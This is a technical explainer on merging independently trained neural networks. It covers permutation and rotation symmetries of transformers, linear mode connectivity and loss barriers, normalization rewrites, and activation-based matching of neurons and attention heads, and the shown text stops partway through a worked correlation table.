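# Aligning and merging independently trained transformers: permutation symmetry and linear mode connectivity

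## Why averaging two separately trained networks fails

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. They are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and changes them a little at each step, using a small random batch of training examples. Each change is meant to lower the loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, usually end up about equally good, but their weights do not match position by position.

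Model merging is the attempt to combine separately trained networks into one by working directly on their weights. The alternatives take more compute or memory. An ensemble keeps and runs both networks, then averages their outputs. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old ones, which *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (Singh and Jaggi, 2019) estimates takes roughly as much compute as training from scratch. The simplest merge is to average each weight of network A with the weight in the same position in network B.

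Averaging separately trained networks usually works very badly. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) averaged pairs of ResNet-18s, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The trained networks misclassified about 17% of test images. Averaging two of them raised the error on the training images by 89.7 percentage points. Random guessing among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, so the averaged network kept almost nothing of what either network had learned. But for networks with a single hidden layer trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, averaging raised the error by less than two percentage points.

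The equal average of networks A and B is the midpoint of the straight line between their weights. This line is called the interpolation path, and each point on it is a network with weights λA + (1−λ)B for some λ from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is how far the loss on this path rises above a baseline set by the endpoints, A and B (papers differ slightly on the baseline). When the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity (LMC), where a "mode" is a low-loss solution that training has reached.

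### Two hidden units in the wrong order

A hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. Take ReLU for that function: it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Network A has one input x and two hidden units. The first computes ReLU(x), the second ReLU(−x), and the output is the first minus the second:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

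Network A outputs 3 − 0 = 3 for x = 3 and 0 − 3 = −3 for x = −3. Network B is A with its two hidden units swapped. Each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, so B computes the same function.

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Average after swapping B's units back | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |

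Two perfect networks average to one that outputs zero whatever the input. Swap B's units back first, and the average is perfect again.

Merging also fails away from the midpoint. At a point λ on the path, every weight equals A's weight times c, where c = 2λ − 1. The hidden layer contributes one factor of c and the output weights another, so the network returns c²x. For example, a mixture of three parts A to one part B (λ = 3/4, c = 1/2) returns only x/4. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of A and B instead of their weights, would return x. The results differ because the output depends on products of weights from successive layers, and the product of two averages is not the average of two products.

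The example is artificial because B is an exact reordering of A. Two real training runs do not produce exact reorderings of each other. Whether they come close enough is an empirical question, which researchers reached somewhat indirectly.

### Networks that share part of their training

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term linear mode connectivity. Earlier work had shown that curved paths of low loss connect separately trained image networks, but that the loss generally does not stay low along the straight line between them. Frankle and colleagues wanted to know how much the random order of the training data determines where a run ends up, and were not trying to merge networks.

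In "Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis", Frankle et al. trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own random data order and random image distortions. They then measured the error at 30 points along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. They counted the networks as connected if the error increased by less than 2%.

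With k = 0, the copies start from identical weights and differ only in their later training. Error along the straight line between their weights still rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, LeNet on MNIST, where it rose by less than a percentage point. With enough shared training before the split, the copies ended in the same linearly connected region. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 needed 2,000 shared steps, or 3% of training, and VGG-16, another image network, needed 1.5%. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, ResNet-50 needed about 20% and Inception-v3 about 16%, judged by error on the test images.

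Having less time to drift apart does not seem to explain why copies that split late stay close. Frankle and colleagues gave copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after the split, with the learning-rate schedule restarted, and the results were indistinguishable from those of copies trained only for the remaining time.

Starting from the same weights is therefore not enough for averaging to work, but two copies can often be averaged if they also share the early part of training. A natural explanation is that each hidden unit has settled into a role by the time the copies split, so unit 7 does much the same job in both afterwards. The experiment does not test this explanation, because it compares the copies without trying to reorder their units.

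Fine-tuning is a more extreme version of the late split. Two people take the same pretrained checkpoint and each train it a little further, on their own data or with their own settings. Averaging the resulting models directly often works. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (Verma and Elbayad, 2024) recounts that Wortsman and colleagues did this in 2022 and reached what was then the best accuracy on ImageNet. It adds that nothing guarantees success, since fine-tuned copies can also end in different low-loss regions. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), covers models with different initializations and models fine-tuned from one base model in separate parts. Success with fine-tuned copies is very weak evidence that averaging will work for separately trained models, because the copies never lost their common ordering.

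### From reordered units to a conjecture

Robert Hecht-Nielsen noted in 1990 that a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing its function, according to *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022). In 1993, *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, by An Mei Chen, Haw-minn Lu and Hecht-Nielsen, showed that certain sign flips of the weights also leave the output unchanged in networks that use tanh instead of ReLU, and that the reorderings and sign flips together form an algebraic group. Any change of weights that keeps the output the same for every input is called a symmetry. Transformers have several symmetries that are not reorderings.

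A layer of n units can be ordered in n! ways, and the counts for different layers multiply. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^3498 equivalent arrangements of the same weights for a small network with three hidden layers of 512 units, and 10^55109 for ResNet-50. Training does not favor any one arrangement, so two runs that learned exactly the same units would almost certainly store them in different orders. Averaging their weights would then fail as it does in the two-unit example.

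The obvious remedy is to reorder one network's neurons before averaging. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, Ashmore and Gashler were the first to try matching algorithms for this, in 2015. Singh and Jaggi turned matching into a general method of merging. They argued that plain averaging fails because neuron p in one model may behave quite differently from neuron p in the other and much like neuron p + 1. They matched neurons layer by layer using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for moving one collection of masses onto another over the smallest total distance. Here the masses are a layer's neurons, and the distance between two neurons is the distance between their activations (the values they produce on sample inputs) or between their incoming weights.

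The result may split a neuron of A between several neurons of B. Singh and Jaggi wanted this soft matching because they thought exact one-to-one matches were unlikely in practice. Their merged networks clearly outperformed plain averaging, but still needed some further training to replace an ensemble.

Entezari and colleagues proposed what they call a bold conjecture: most SGD solutions belong to a set whose members can be permuted so that no barrier remains on the line between any two of them. Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape over all possible weights, with each solution at the bottom of a basin. If the conjecture holds, the many basins are essentially one basin repeated under different orderings of the units. The formal version applies only to networks above some width (the number of units per layer). It requires a rule that assigns each solution a permutation, and it requires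 SGD to land in the set with high probability.

The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. Its error bound shrinks with the width h as h^(−1/(2d+4)), where d is the number of inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the exponent is −1/1572, and the bound shrinks so slowly that it is almost uninformative for networks of practical size.

Trying every permutation of hidden units is infeasible beyond tiny networks, so Entezari and colleagues used simulated annealing, which searches by making random trial changes. Applied to two networks at a time, it considerably lowered the loss barrier between them for shallow networks on easy datasets, in some cases to zero. It found no improvement for VGG and ResNet.

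They then built a comparison set for which the conjecture holds by construction, by randomly shuffling the units of one trained network. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers between shuffled copies varied with width, depth and dataset much as the barriers between separate runs did. They took this as strong support for the conjecture, but it seems weaker for deep networks, because once both kinds of average perform at chance, they look alike whatever the cause. The search for a permutation also failed on the shuffled ResNets, where a perfect one existed, so its failure on the separately trained ones is not evidence against the conjecture.

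The following year, Ainsworth and colleagues supplied the better search that had been missing. *Git Re-Basin* gives three ways to choose the permutation: from the units' activations, from the weights alone, or by training the permutation itself to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. "Re-basin" means moving B's solution into A's basin by permuting it. Using the weight-based method, the paper reported the first zero-barrier line between two separately trained ResNets, a pair of ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10.

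Those ResNets were wider than the standard model, and at the standard width a barrier remained. On ImageNet the methods cut the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed, without SGD, a pair of solutions that no permutation can connect. So if permutations do make two networks connectable, that depends on the solutions SGD tends to find, because the architecture alone does not guarantee it. They concluded that permutation symmetry is a necessary part of the explanation but not all of it.

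Frederik Benzing and colleagues were more doubtful from the start. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022), they reported that a notable barrier remains between convolutional image networks even after permutation, and that SGD with large learning rates seems to reach solutions that differ by more than a permutation. Experiments alone can't settle the disagreement, because a failed search may have missed a good permutation, and 10^55109 candidates are too many to check.

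According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the evidence up to then supported only a weak form of the conjecture, in which each pair of networks gets its own permutation. The strong form requires one permutation per network that works with all the others at once, and it is the form needed to claim that the networks share a single basin.

### The parts of a transformer

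Nearly all of this early work was on plain layered networks and image classifiers. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has more kinds of parts to align.

It takes a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. That vector runs through all the layers, and each layer reads from it and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer has two sublayers:

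- The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work side by side, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices produce a score for every pair of tokens, and a function called softmax turns the scores into proportions. The value matrix extracts something from each token, the head averages these extracts in those proportions, and the output matrix writes the result into the stream. The product of query and key is the head's QK circuit, and the product of value and output is its OV circuit.
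- The feed-forward sublayer handles each token separately. It computes W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets, and φ is a function such as ReLU. This is an ordinary network with one hidden layer, a large relative of the two-unit example.

Normalization steps control the stream's size. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry.

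One can reorder the hidden units of each feed-forward sublayer independently, and can also reorder whole attention heads, since their contributions are added together. But every layer adds to the same residual stream vector, so each entry has to mean the same thing from the first layer to the last, and any reordering of the stream must be the same throughout the model. Verma and Elbayad point to this constraint as a likely difficulty. They merged pairs drawn from five versions of the language model BERT that differed in random initialization and data order, and permuting before averaging gave consistently lower loss barriers than plain averaging.

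Permutations alone lower the barrier between transformers but often don't remove it. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, use a wider set of symmetries that includes rotations of the residual stream. They report low and in some cases zero barriers between separately trained models, for GPT-2, a language model, and for Vision Transformers, which process images. They describe these as the first such results for either.

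### Same function and same representation

A vanished loss barrier does not prove that two models are "the same", which could mean either functionally or representationally equivalent. Two models are functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs on every input or, in a looser sense, approximately the same outputs on a given distribution of data. They are representationally equivalent if a transformation from a stated class, such as permutations or rotations, maps the internal activations of one model onto those of the other.

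A loss barrier does not directly measure whether two networks compute the same function or whether their representations match up to a permutation of units. Networks A and B in the two-unit example compute the same function, and their hidden units match after a swap, but averaging their weights gives a network that outputs zero. A flat loss path also doesn't prove that the endpoints agree, because two models can have the same average loss while making mistakes on different inputs.

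## Which weight changes leave a transformer's output the same

Swapping the two hidden units in the earlier example multiplies the first weight matrix by a permutation matrix and the second by that permutation's inverse. Nearly every known symmetry of a transformer has this form, but the matrices that can replace the permutation differ from one part of the model to another.

Suppose two weight matrices W₁ and W₂ act one after the other, with a function φ between them. From here on a token's vector x is a row, so weights multiply it from the right and the output is φ(xW₁)W₂. Replace W₁ with W₁S and W₂ with S⁻¹W₂, for some invertible matrix S. The output becomes φ(xW₁S)S⁻¹W₂, and S cancels against its inverse if

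φ(zS) = φ(z)S for every z.

Theus and colleagues base their account of transformer symmetries on this condition. Every invertible S satisfies it when there is nothing between the two matrices, but very few do when there is an elementwise function such as ReLU between them.

### Feed-forward units

In row notation the feed-forward sublayer computes φ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. For any permutation matrix P, whose inverse is its transpose Pᵀ, the new weights

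W₁′ = W₁P, b₁′ = b₁P, W₂′ = PᵀW₂

give the same output. This works because φ handles each entry separately, so reordering the entries before φ or after it comes to the same thing. A matrix that mixes entries fails. If two units have inputs 1 and −1, for instance, the ReLU of their sum is 0 but the sum of their ReLUs is 1.

Units with ReLU activations can be rescaled as well as reordered. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output the same. GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that GPT-2 and BERT use, lacks this property.

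Many recent language models have gated feed-forward layers, which compute

(φ(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up)W_down,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A reordering now has to move the columns of both W_gate and W_up along with the rows of W_down. There is also a rescaling symmetry, which Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, include in their list. For any diagonal matrix S without zeros on its diagonal, replace W_up with W_upS and W_down with S⁻¹W_down. The "up" branch never passes through φ, so each factor travels straight to W_down and cancels there. The factors can be negative too. The gate branch has to stay as it is.

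### Attention heads and the matrices inside them

Let X hold one token per row. A head of size d_h computes

softmax(XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ / √d_h) XW_VW_O.

Because the sublayer sums its heads' outputs, reordering the heads leaves the result the same as long as each head's four matrices move together. Spreading one head's dimensions across several others would change the output, because each head has its own softmax.

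Within a head, the query and key matrices meet only in the product W_QW_Kᵀ, with nothing between them. Any invertible matrix M of size d_h × d_h can go in:

W_Q′ = W_QM, W_K′ = W_KM⁻ᵀ, so that W_Q′W_K′ᵀ = W_QMM⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ.

M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M. In the simplest case, doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves every attention score unchanged. A query or key bias is transformed in the same way as its weight matrix.

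The value and output matrices have the same freedom, with a second invertible matrix N: W_V′ = W_VN and W_O′ = N⁻¹W_O. The model applies the softmax proportions between these two matrices, but N and N⁻¹ still cancel because the proportions mix rows, which are tokens, while N mixes columns.

So a head's function depends only on its QK and OV circuits, and infinitely many pairs of matrices produce the same circuit. Theus and colleagues use the two products as the canonical description of a head, leaving out M and N. The products are enough to match the heads of model A to those of model B, but not to average them, because a merge averages W_Q and W_K separately. For example, if each matrix were a single number, A could have query and key weights of 1 and 1, and B could have 10 and 0.1. Both products are 1, but the averaged weights are 5.5 and 0.55, whose product is about 3.

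*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that an attention layer without position encoding has no other symmetries, under two conditions. Every weight matrix must have full rank d_h, and no two heads within a layer can share the same QK product. If two such layers give the same output on every input, they have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and applying one M and one N per head turns one layer into the other. Almost every choice of weights meets these conditions. The second condition rules out layers where two heads have identical attention patterns, because part of one head's OV circuit could then be moved to the other without changing the sum of their outputs.

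### What rotary position encoding takes away

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs a way to encode positions. The original transformer added a fixed vector of sines and cosines to each token. Tran and colleagues show that this does not change the symmetries of attention, because the vector only shifts the input, and two layers that agree on all shifted inputs agree on all inputs.

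Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many current language models use, acts inside the head. It groups the d_h dimensions of each query and key into d_h/2 pairs, treats every pair as a point in a plane, and turns that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own speed of rotation. Leaving out the constant √d_h, the score between tokens at positions m and n becomes

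x_m W_Q R_{m−n} W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ,

where R_{m−n} is a matrix of plane rotations that depends only on the distance between the tokens.

A matrix now sits between query and key. Insert M as before and the middle of the expression reads MR_{m−n}M⁻¹, which equals R_{m−n} only if M commutes with the rotation. This has to hold at every distance. Since the planes turn at different speeds, M can't mix one plane with another. Within a plane it must have the form

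| | |
|---|---|
| a | −b |
| b | a |

with a and b not both zero, which is a rotation combined with a change of scale. These 2 × 2 matrices multiply like complex numbers, and so do plane rotations, which is why they commute. In effect one may turn a query pair and the matching key pair by the same angle, and stretch one by the factor by which the other shrinks. For a head of size 64, the QK freedom falls from 64² = 4,096 parameters to 64. The OV freedom is unaffected, as RoPE does not touch values or outputs.

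Tran and colleagues also prove that no other weight changes leave an attention layer's output the same. Their theorem again assumes full-rank matrices, and also that the score matrices are nonzero at every distance and that any two heads in a layer differ at some distance. The main step is to show that heads are linearly independent, meaning that a sum of heads with different score functions is zero on every input only if all the OV products are zero. Multiplying out the softmax denominators turns such a sum into a combination of exponentials with polynomial coefficients, and known results about these expressions then imply that the OV products are zero. Applying this result to the difference between two layers that compute the same function shows that their heads match one to one.

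They conclude that RoPE attention represents a strictly larger class of functions than ordinary attention, and they offer this as a reason for its popularity. The set of functions for RoPE does have more dimensions, because RoPE has the same number of weights and fewer redundant directions. But it does not contain the set for ordinary attention, because a RoPE head whose rotations all vary with position cannot in general produce scores that ignore distance. The explanation for RoPE's popularity is speculative, since RoPE has more obvious attractions, such as encoding relative positions directly.

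### One rotation for the whole residual stream

The symmetries so far stay inside one sublayer. The residual stream runs through all of them, and in a pre-norm transformer, the usual design for recent language models, each sublayer F updates it by

x ← x + F(Norm(x)).

If we replace x with xS throughout, the embedding must output xS, and every sublayer must undo S on its input and apply S to its output. Adding a sublayer's output z to x then gives the original sum multiplied by S, because xS + zS = (x + z)S. As with reorderings, S must be the same everywhere, since the skip connection that carries x forward has no weights that could convert one S into another.

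Normalization decides which S qualify. RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* introduced in 2019 as a simpler alternative to LayerNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries without subtracting the mean. In practice it then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Without the gain it is

RMSNorm₀(x) = √d · x/‖x‖,

where d is the width of the stream and ‖x‖ is the length of x. An orthogonal matrix G, one with GGᵀ = I, preserves lengths. Hence ‖xG‖ = ‖x‖ and RMSNorm₀(xG) = RMSNorm₀(x)G, which is exactly the condition that S has to meet. Orthogonal matrices include reflections as well as rotations, but "rotation" will do for both here.

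Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, turned this into a theorem about whole transformers. The following changes leave the output the same:

- Multiply the embeddings by G on the right, including any learned position embeddings.
- Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Gᵀ on the left. These are the query, key and value matrices, the first feed-forward matrix (or the gate and up matrices) and the final matrix that turns the stream into predictions.
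- Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream, and its bias, by G on the right. These are the attention output matrices and the last feed-forward matrices.
- Leave all other biases alone.

In the changed model, a token's embedding is xG instead of x, and normalization turns it into RMSNorm₀(x)G. The first reading matrix includes a factor of Gᵀ, which cancels G, so the queries, keys, values and hidden units are the same as before. The sublayer then writes zG instead of z, so the stream holds (x + z)G. The same thing happens in each later sublayer, and the final matrix cancels the remaining G, so the output is unchanged.

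Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the residual stream so that its least important directions lined up with single coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. Their goal was to make the model smaller, not to merge models. *QuaRot* (2024) also rotates the stream, but does so to run language models in 4-bit arithmetic.

Li and Shen add a single positive scale factor g for the whole stream. Every write becomes g times larger, and RMSNorm divides g out before the next read. Real implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Because of this constant, scaling by g changes the output very slightly, but rotations still preserve it exactly.

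The rotation matrix can also be rectangular. A matrix G with d rows and D > d columns can still satisfy GGᵀ = I, and Theus and colleagues use such matrices to place a narrow model inside a wider one without changing its function. The reading matrices then need an extra factor of √(d/D), because spreading the same vector over more coordinates lowers its root mean square.

### Rewriting LayerNorm as RMSNorm

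GPT-2 and many Vision Transformers use LayerNorm, which does not commute with an arbitrary rotation because it subtracts the mean and has learned parameters. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting the mean singles out one direction, the vector of all ones. A rotation that moves this direction does not commute with LayerNorm. But a pre-norm LayerNorm model can be rewritten as an exactly equivalent model that uses RMSNorm without learned parameters. Ashkboos and colleagues introduced this three-step conversion, and Li and Shen spell out its algebra.

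The first step is to separate centering from the rest of LayerNorm. Subtracting the mean of a row vector x is the same as multiplying x by the matrix C = I − (1/d)𝟏𝟏ᵀ, where 𝟏 is a column of ones. The standard deviation of x is the root mean square of the centered vector xC, so LayerNorm without its learned parameters equals RMSNorm₀(xC). For x = (5, 1, 3), the mean is 3 and the centered vector is (2, −2, 0). Its root mean square is √(8/3) ≈ 1.63, so both expressions give about (1.22, −1.22, 0).

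The second step is to move the centering to where vectors enter the stream. Centering a sum is the same as summing centered terms, so one can replace the embeddings E with EC, each writing matrix W_out with W_outC, and each writing bias b_out with b_outC. The stream then always has mean zero, so the normalization step no longer needs to subtract the mean. Removing the original stream's mean doesn't change the output, because every sublayer and the final prediction matrix received the stream through a LayerNorm that already removed it.

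Third, fold in the learned parameters. Let n be the normalized vector, γ the gain, β the offset, and W and b the weights and bias of the matrix that reads the result. Writing Γ for the diagonal matrix with γ on its diagonal,

(nΓ + β)W + b = n(ΓW) + (b + βW).

The third step folds the gain into the next weight matrix and the offset into the next bias. This leaves only RMSNorm₀, so the residual stream can be rotated in any way without changing the output, provided the weights are rotated to match. A model that already uses RMSNorm needs only this step.

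The rewrite affects merging in two ways. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. A rotation alone would preserve this sharing, but folding the last gain into the prediction matrix breaks it, so the rewritten model has to store two matrices. The rewrite also changes which models lie on the straight line between two models, because averaging their gains and matrices separately gives a different model from averaging the folded products. Tran and colleagues therefore call connectivity between rewritten LayerNorm models a variant of linear mode connectivity.

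### When the gain has to stay

What if the gain is not folded away? Then the normalized vector, gain included, has to rotate along with the stream. We need a new diagonal gain matrix Γ′ with

GΓ′ = ΓG.

Entry by entry, this is G_ij γ′_j = γ_i G_ij. Wherever G_ij is not zero, the old gain of coordinate i must equal the new gain of coordinate j. If all the old gains differ, each column of G can have only one nonzero entry, and since G is orthogonal, that entry is 1 or −1. G is then a signed permutation, which reorders coordinates and may flip some of their signs. Two coordinates can rotate into each other only if they have equal gains. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) states that, for a whole model, signed permutations are the largest possible group of rotations if, for every pair of coordinates, at least one RMSNorm layer has different gains for the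 two.

Sign flips are still a symmetry of RMSNorm because squaring removes signs, so the root mean square stays the same, and multiplying an entry by −1 commutes with multiplying it by a gain. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which can change when only some signs flip. For example, flipping the last sign of (5, 1, 3) lowers the mean from 3 to 1, so the centered vector changes from (2, −2, 0) to (4, 0, −4), whereas a symmetry would have changed only the sign of the centered vector's last entry. Flipping every sign still works because the mean flips too. LayerNorm with its gain in place therefore allows any reordering, with or without flipping every sign, but it doesn't allow flipping only some of them.

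All this would be a side issue if one could always fold the gain. In post-norm models one can't. BERT and the original transformer use this older arrangement, in which normalization comes after the addition:

x ← Norm(x + F(x)).

In a pre-norm model, normalization acts on a copy of the stream that goes only to the sublayer, so the sublayer's first matrix can absorb the gain Γ. In a post-norm model, the normalized vector nΓ + β is the stream, so it goes both to the next sublayer and, through the skip connection, to the next addition. That sublayer's first matrix can absorb Γ, but the skip connection has no matrix that could, and adding one would change the architecture.

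When the gain cannot be moved off the residual path, the condition GΓ′ = ΓG applies, and gains that differ between coordinates rule out general rotations. For BERT, this leaves only reorderings of the stream's coordinates and a change of overall sign. The permutations that Verma and Elbayad applied to BERT's residual stream were therefore not needlessly restrictive.

The obstacle to rotation is the normalization's gain, not its position. Ashkboos and colleagues write their proof with the normalization after the addition, and the proof holds because their RMSNorm has no parameters. *QuaRot* explicitly assumes a pre-norm model and absorbs any rescaling into neighboring matrices before rotating.

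### Four classes of symmetry

Theus and colleagues sort these symmetries into four classes, from the most restricted to the freest.

| Class | Matrices | Where it applies in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | A single 1 in each row and column | Feed-forward units with GELU |
| Semi-permutation | Can also split one unit into several, with shares that add up to 1 | ReLU units, attention heads |
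| Orthogonal | Rotations and reflections | Residual stream with RMSNorm |
| Invertible | Any matrix with an inverse | QK and OV circuits |

The semi-permutation, the least familiar of these changes, applies where a component satisfies f(x) = f(αx) + f((1−α)x) for every α between 0 and 1, as a ReLU unit does. For example, one can replace the unit with two that keep its outgoing weights and have its incoming weights scaled by 0.3 and 0.7, and their combined output equals the original's. Similarly, one can split an attention head into two heads that have the same QK circuit and whose OV circuits sum to the original.

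The definitions Theus and colleagues give don't quite support their claim that each class is a strict subset of the next. A matrix that splits a unit in half is not orthogonal, because it has a column with entries ½ and ½, whose length is about 0.71 rather than 1. Splitting also requires room for an extra unit. A square semi-permutation matrix has at least one positive entry in every column and at most one in every row, so it is an ordinary permutation. For two models of the same size, the second class therefore adds no exact symmetries to the first. It matters when one model has more units or heads than the other. LayerNorm, which they list as another example of the second class, doesn't satisfy the identity, because it gives the same output for x/2 as for x, so the two halves would add up to twice the original output.

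The rest of the hierarchy is correct, since permutations are a special case of rotations, and rotations are a special case of invertible matrices. The hierarchy also explains why methods designed for image classifiers fell short on transformers. In a plain layered network, an elementwise function follows almost every matrix, so permutations are nearly the only symmetries. A transformer has long stretches with only linear maps and normalization, which also allow continuous symmetries.

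### Counting the freedom

The base-size Vision Transformer and the 160-million-parameter Pythia language model that Li and Shen merge each have 12 layers, a residual stream of width 768, 12 heads of size 64 per layer and 3,072 hidden units in each feed-forward sublayer.

A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. For it to be orthogonal, its columns must all have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other, which imposes 768 × 769/2 = 295,296 conditions. That leaves 294,528 free parameters for the rotation, and the entire model shares one rotation. Each of the 144 heads has a free 64 × 64 matrix for its QK circuit and another for its OV circuit.

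| Symmetry | Without rotary encoding | With rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the residual stream | 294,528 | 294,528 |
| QK circuits | 589,824 | 9,216 |
| OV circuits | 589,824 | 589,824 |
| Total continuous parameters | 1,474,176 | 893,568 |

Without rotary encoding, the QK and OV circuits together have 1,179,648 degrees of freedom, four times as many as the rotation. The heads can also be ordered in about 10^104 ways, and the feed-forward units in about 10^112576 ways.

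The weight matrices in the 12 layers hold about 85 million weights, and the continuous symmetries cover fewer than 2% of the directions in which those weights can vary. That is far too little freedom to make any two models match, so successful alignment still depends on the solutions that training finds.

The count includes only known symmetries. The completeness theorems cover single attention layers, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete description for a whole deep model. A barrier that remains after alignment could in principle come from an undiscovered symmetry.

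### Checking a symmetry on a real model

It is easy to get one of these transformations slightly wrong, for example by transposing a matrix or forgetting a bias. An error of this kind is hard to spot later, because a damaged endpoint simply looks like a badly aligned one. The remedy is to test the code on a single model before aligning anything:

1. Switch off dropout and record the model's raw output scores on a batch of inputs. Random tokens are fine, since a symmetry has to hold for every input.
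2. Rewrite the normalization layers and compare the scores again, before applying any other change.
3. Draw random transformations: shuffled feed-forward units and heads, a random rotation of the stream, and a random invertible matrix for each QK and OV circuit. Avoid nearly singular matrices, which magnify rounding errors.
4. Apply them one type at a time, then all together, and compare the scores after each change.

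The scores will not agree to the last digit, because computers round and the transformed model adds numbers in a different order. Repeating the test in double precision, which carries about 16 significant digits instead of 7, can distinguish rounding from a mistake. A difference due to rounding shrinks by many orders of magnitude, while one due to wrong algebra stays about the same size.

It helps to include a transformation that should change the output. On a model with rotary encoding, a random invertible matrix in the QK circuit should visibly change the attention scores, while a matrix of the restricted kind should not. If neither changes the scores, the code is probably not applying the transformation at all.

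Li and Shen's results show how far low precision can shift a transformed model's output. They report each model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, before and after the transformation. The two figures would be identical in exact arithmetic, but perplexity went from 13.43 to 13.22 for one of their 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models and from 13.03 to 12.98 for the other. Rounding is the likely cause, because they trained most of their transformations in a 16-bit number format. The shifts are tiny compared with the barrier between the two untransformed models, where perplexity reached 558 at the midpoint.

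## Matching neurons and attention heads by their activations

The hidden units of a feed-forward sublayer can go in any order without changing the sublayer's output, so merging models A and B requires ordering B's units to match A's. Activation matching runs both models on the same text and pairs units that respond similarly. Units that are active on the same words probably have similar functions, even if they are in different positions in the weight matrices.

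Verma and Elbayad worked out how to match the parts of a transformer by their activations, and Theus and colleagues later used the method as a baseline.

### From correlations to a new order

For one feed-forward sublayer, the procedure is:

1. Run A and B on the same n tokens and record the value of every hidden unit after the non-linear function. This gives one table per model, with n rows and one column per unit.
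2. Compute the correlation of every unit i in A with every unit j in B across the tokens: C_ij = mean[(a_i − μ_i)(b_j − ν_j)] / (σ_i τ_j). Here a_i and b_j are the two units' values, μ_i and ν_j their means, and σ_i and τ_j their standard deviations.
3. Find the permutation π that makes the sum of the matched correlations C_i,π(i) as large as possible.
4. Let P be the matrix that moves B's unit π(i) to position i. Apply P to B's first weight matrix and bias, and undo it in the second matrix with Pᵀ.
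5. Average the result with A.

Verma and Elbayad subtract the means and divide by the standard deviations because a few features in some pretrained text models have far larger values than the rest and would otherwise dominate the comparison.

Step 3 is a linear assignment problem, which the Jonker–Volgenant algorithm solves exactly in time that grows with the cube of the number of units. This is manageable for a few thousand units. Taking the best remaining pair each time is simpler but can miss the best matching. Suppose A's first unit correlates at 0.9 with B's first and 0.8 with B's second, while A's second unit correlates at 0.8 with B's first and 0.1 with B's second. Taking the 0.9 pair first leaves only the 0.1 pair, for a total of 1.0, while the other pairing totals 1.6.

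The permutation is optimal only for the sum of correlations, though. The procedure does not use the merged model's loss, so a different permutation may well produce a better merge.

One pass through each model is enough to match all the layers, because reordering B's units changes the order of their activations but not the values. The same method can also match layers within one model. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) uses it to align several feed-forward sublayers of a transformer so that they can share one set of weights.

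### Matching heads in two stages

Matching attention layers takes more care because features can't be moved from one head to another. The order of the heads and the order of the features inside each head can both differ between A and B, and the best feature order inside a head depends on which head it is paired with.

Verma and Elbayad record the heads' outputs just before the output matrix, where they are concatenated into one vector. They compute a single correlation matrix between A's vector and B's, and divide it into blocks, one for each pair of a head in A and a head in B. For each pair, they solve an assignment problem to find the order of features with the highest total correlation, and use that total as the pair's score. They then solve another assignment problem to find the pairing of heads with the highest total score.

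Take two models with two heads each and two features per head. The correlations are:

| | B1, feature 1 | B1, feature 2 | B2, feature 1 | B2, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, feature 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| A1, feature 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A2, feature 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
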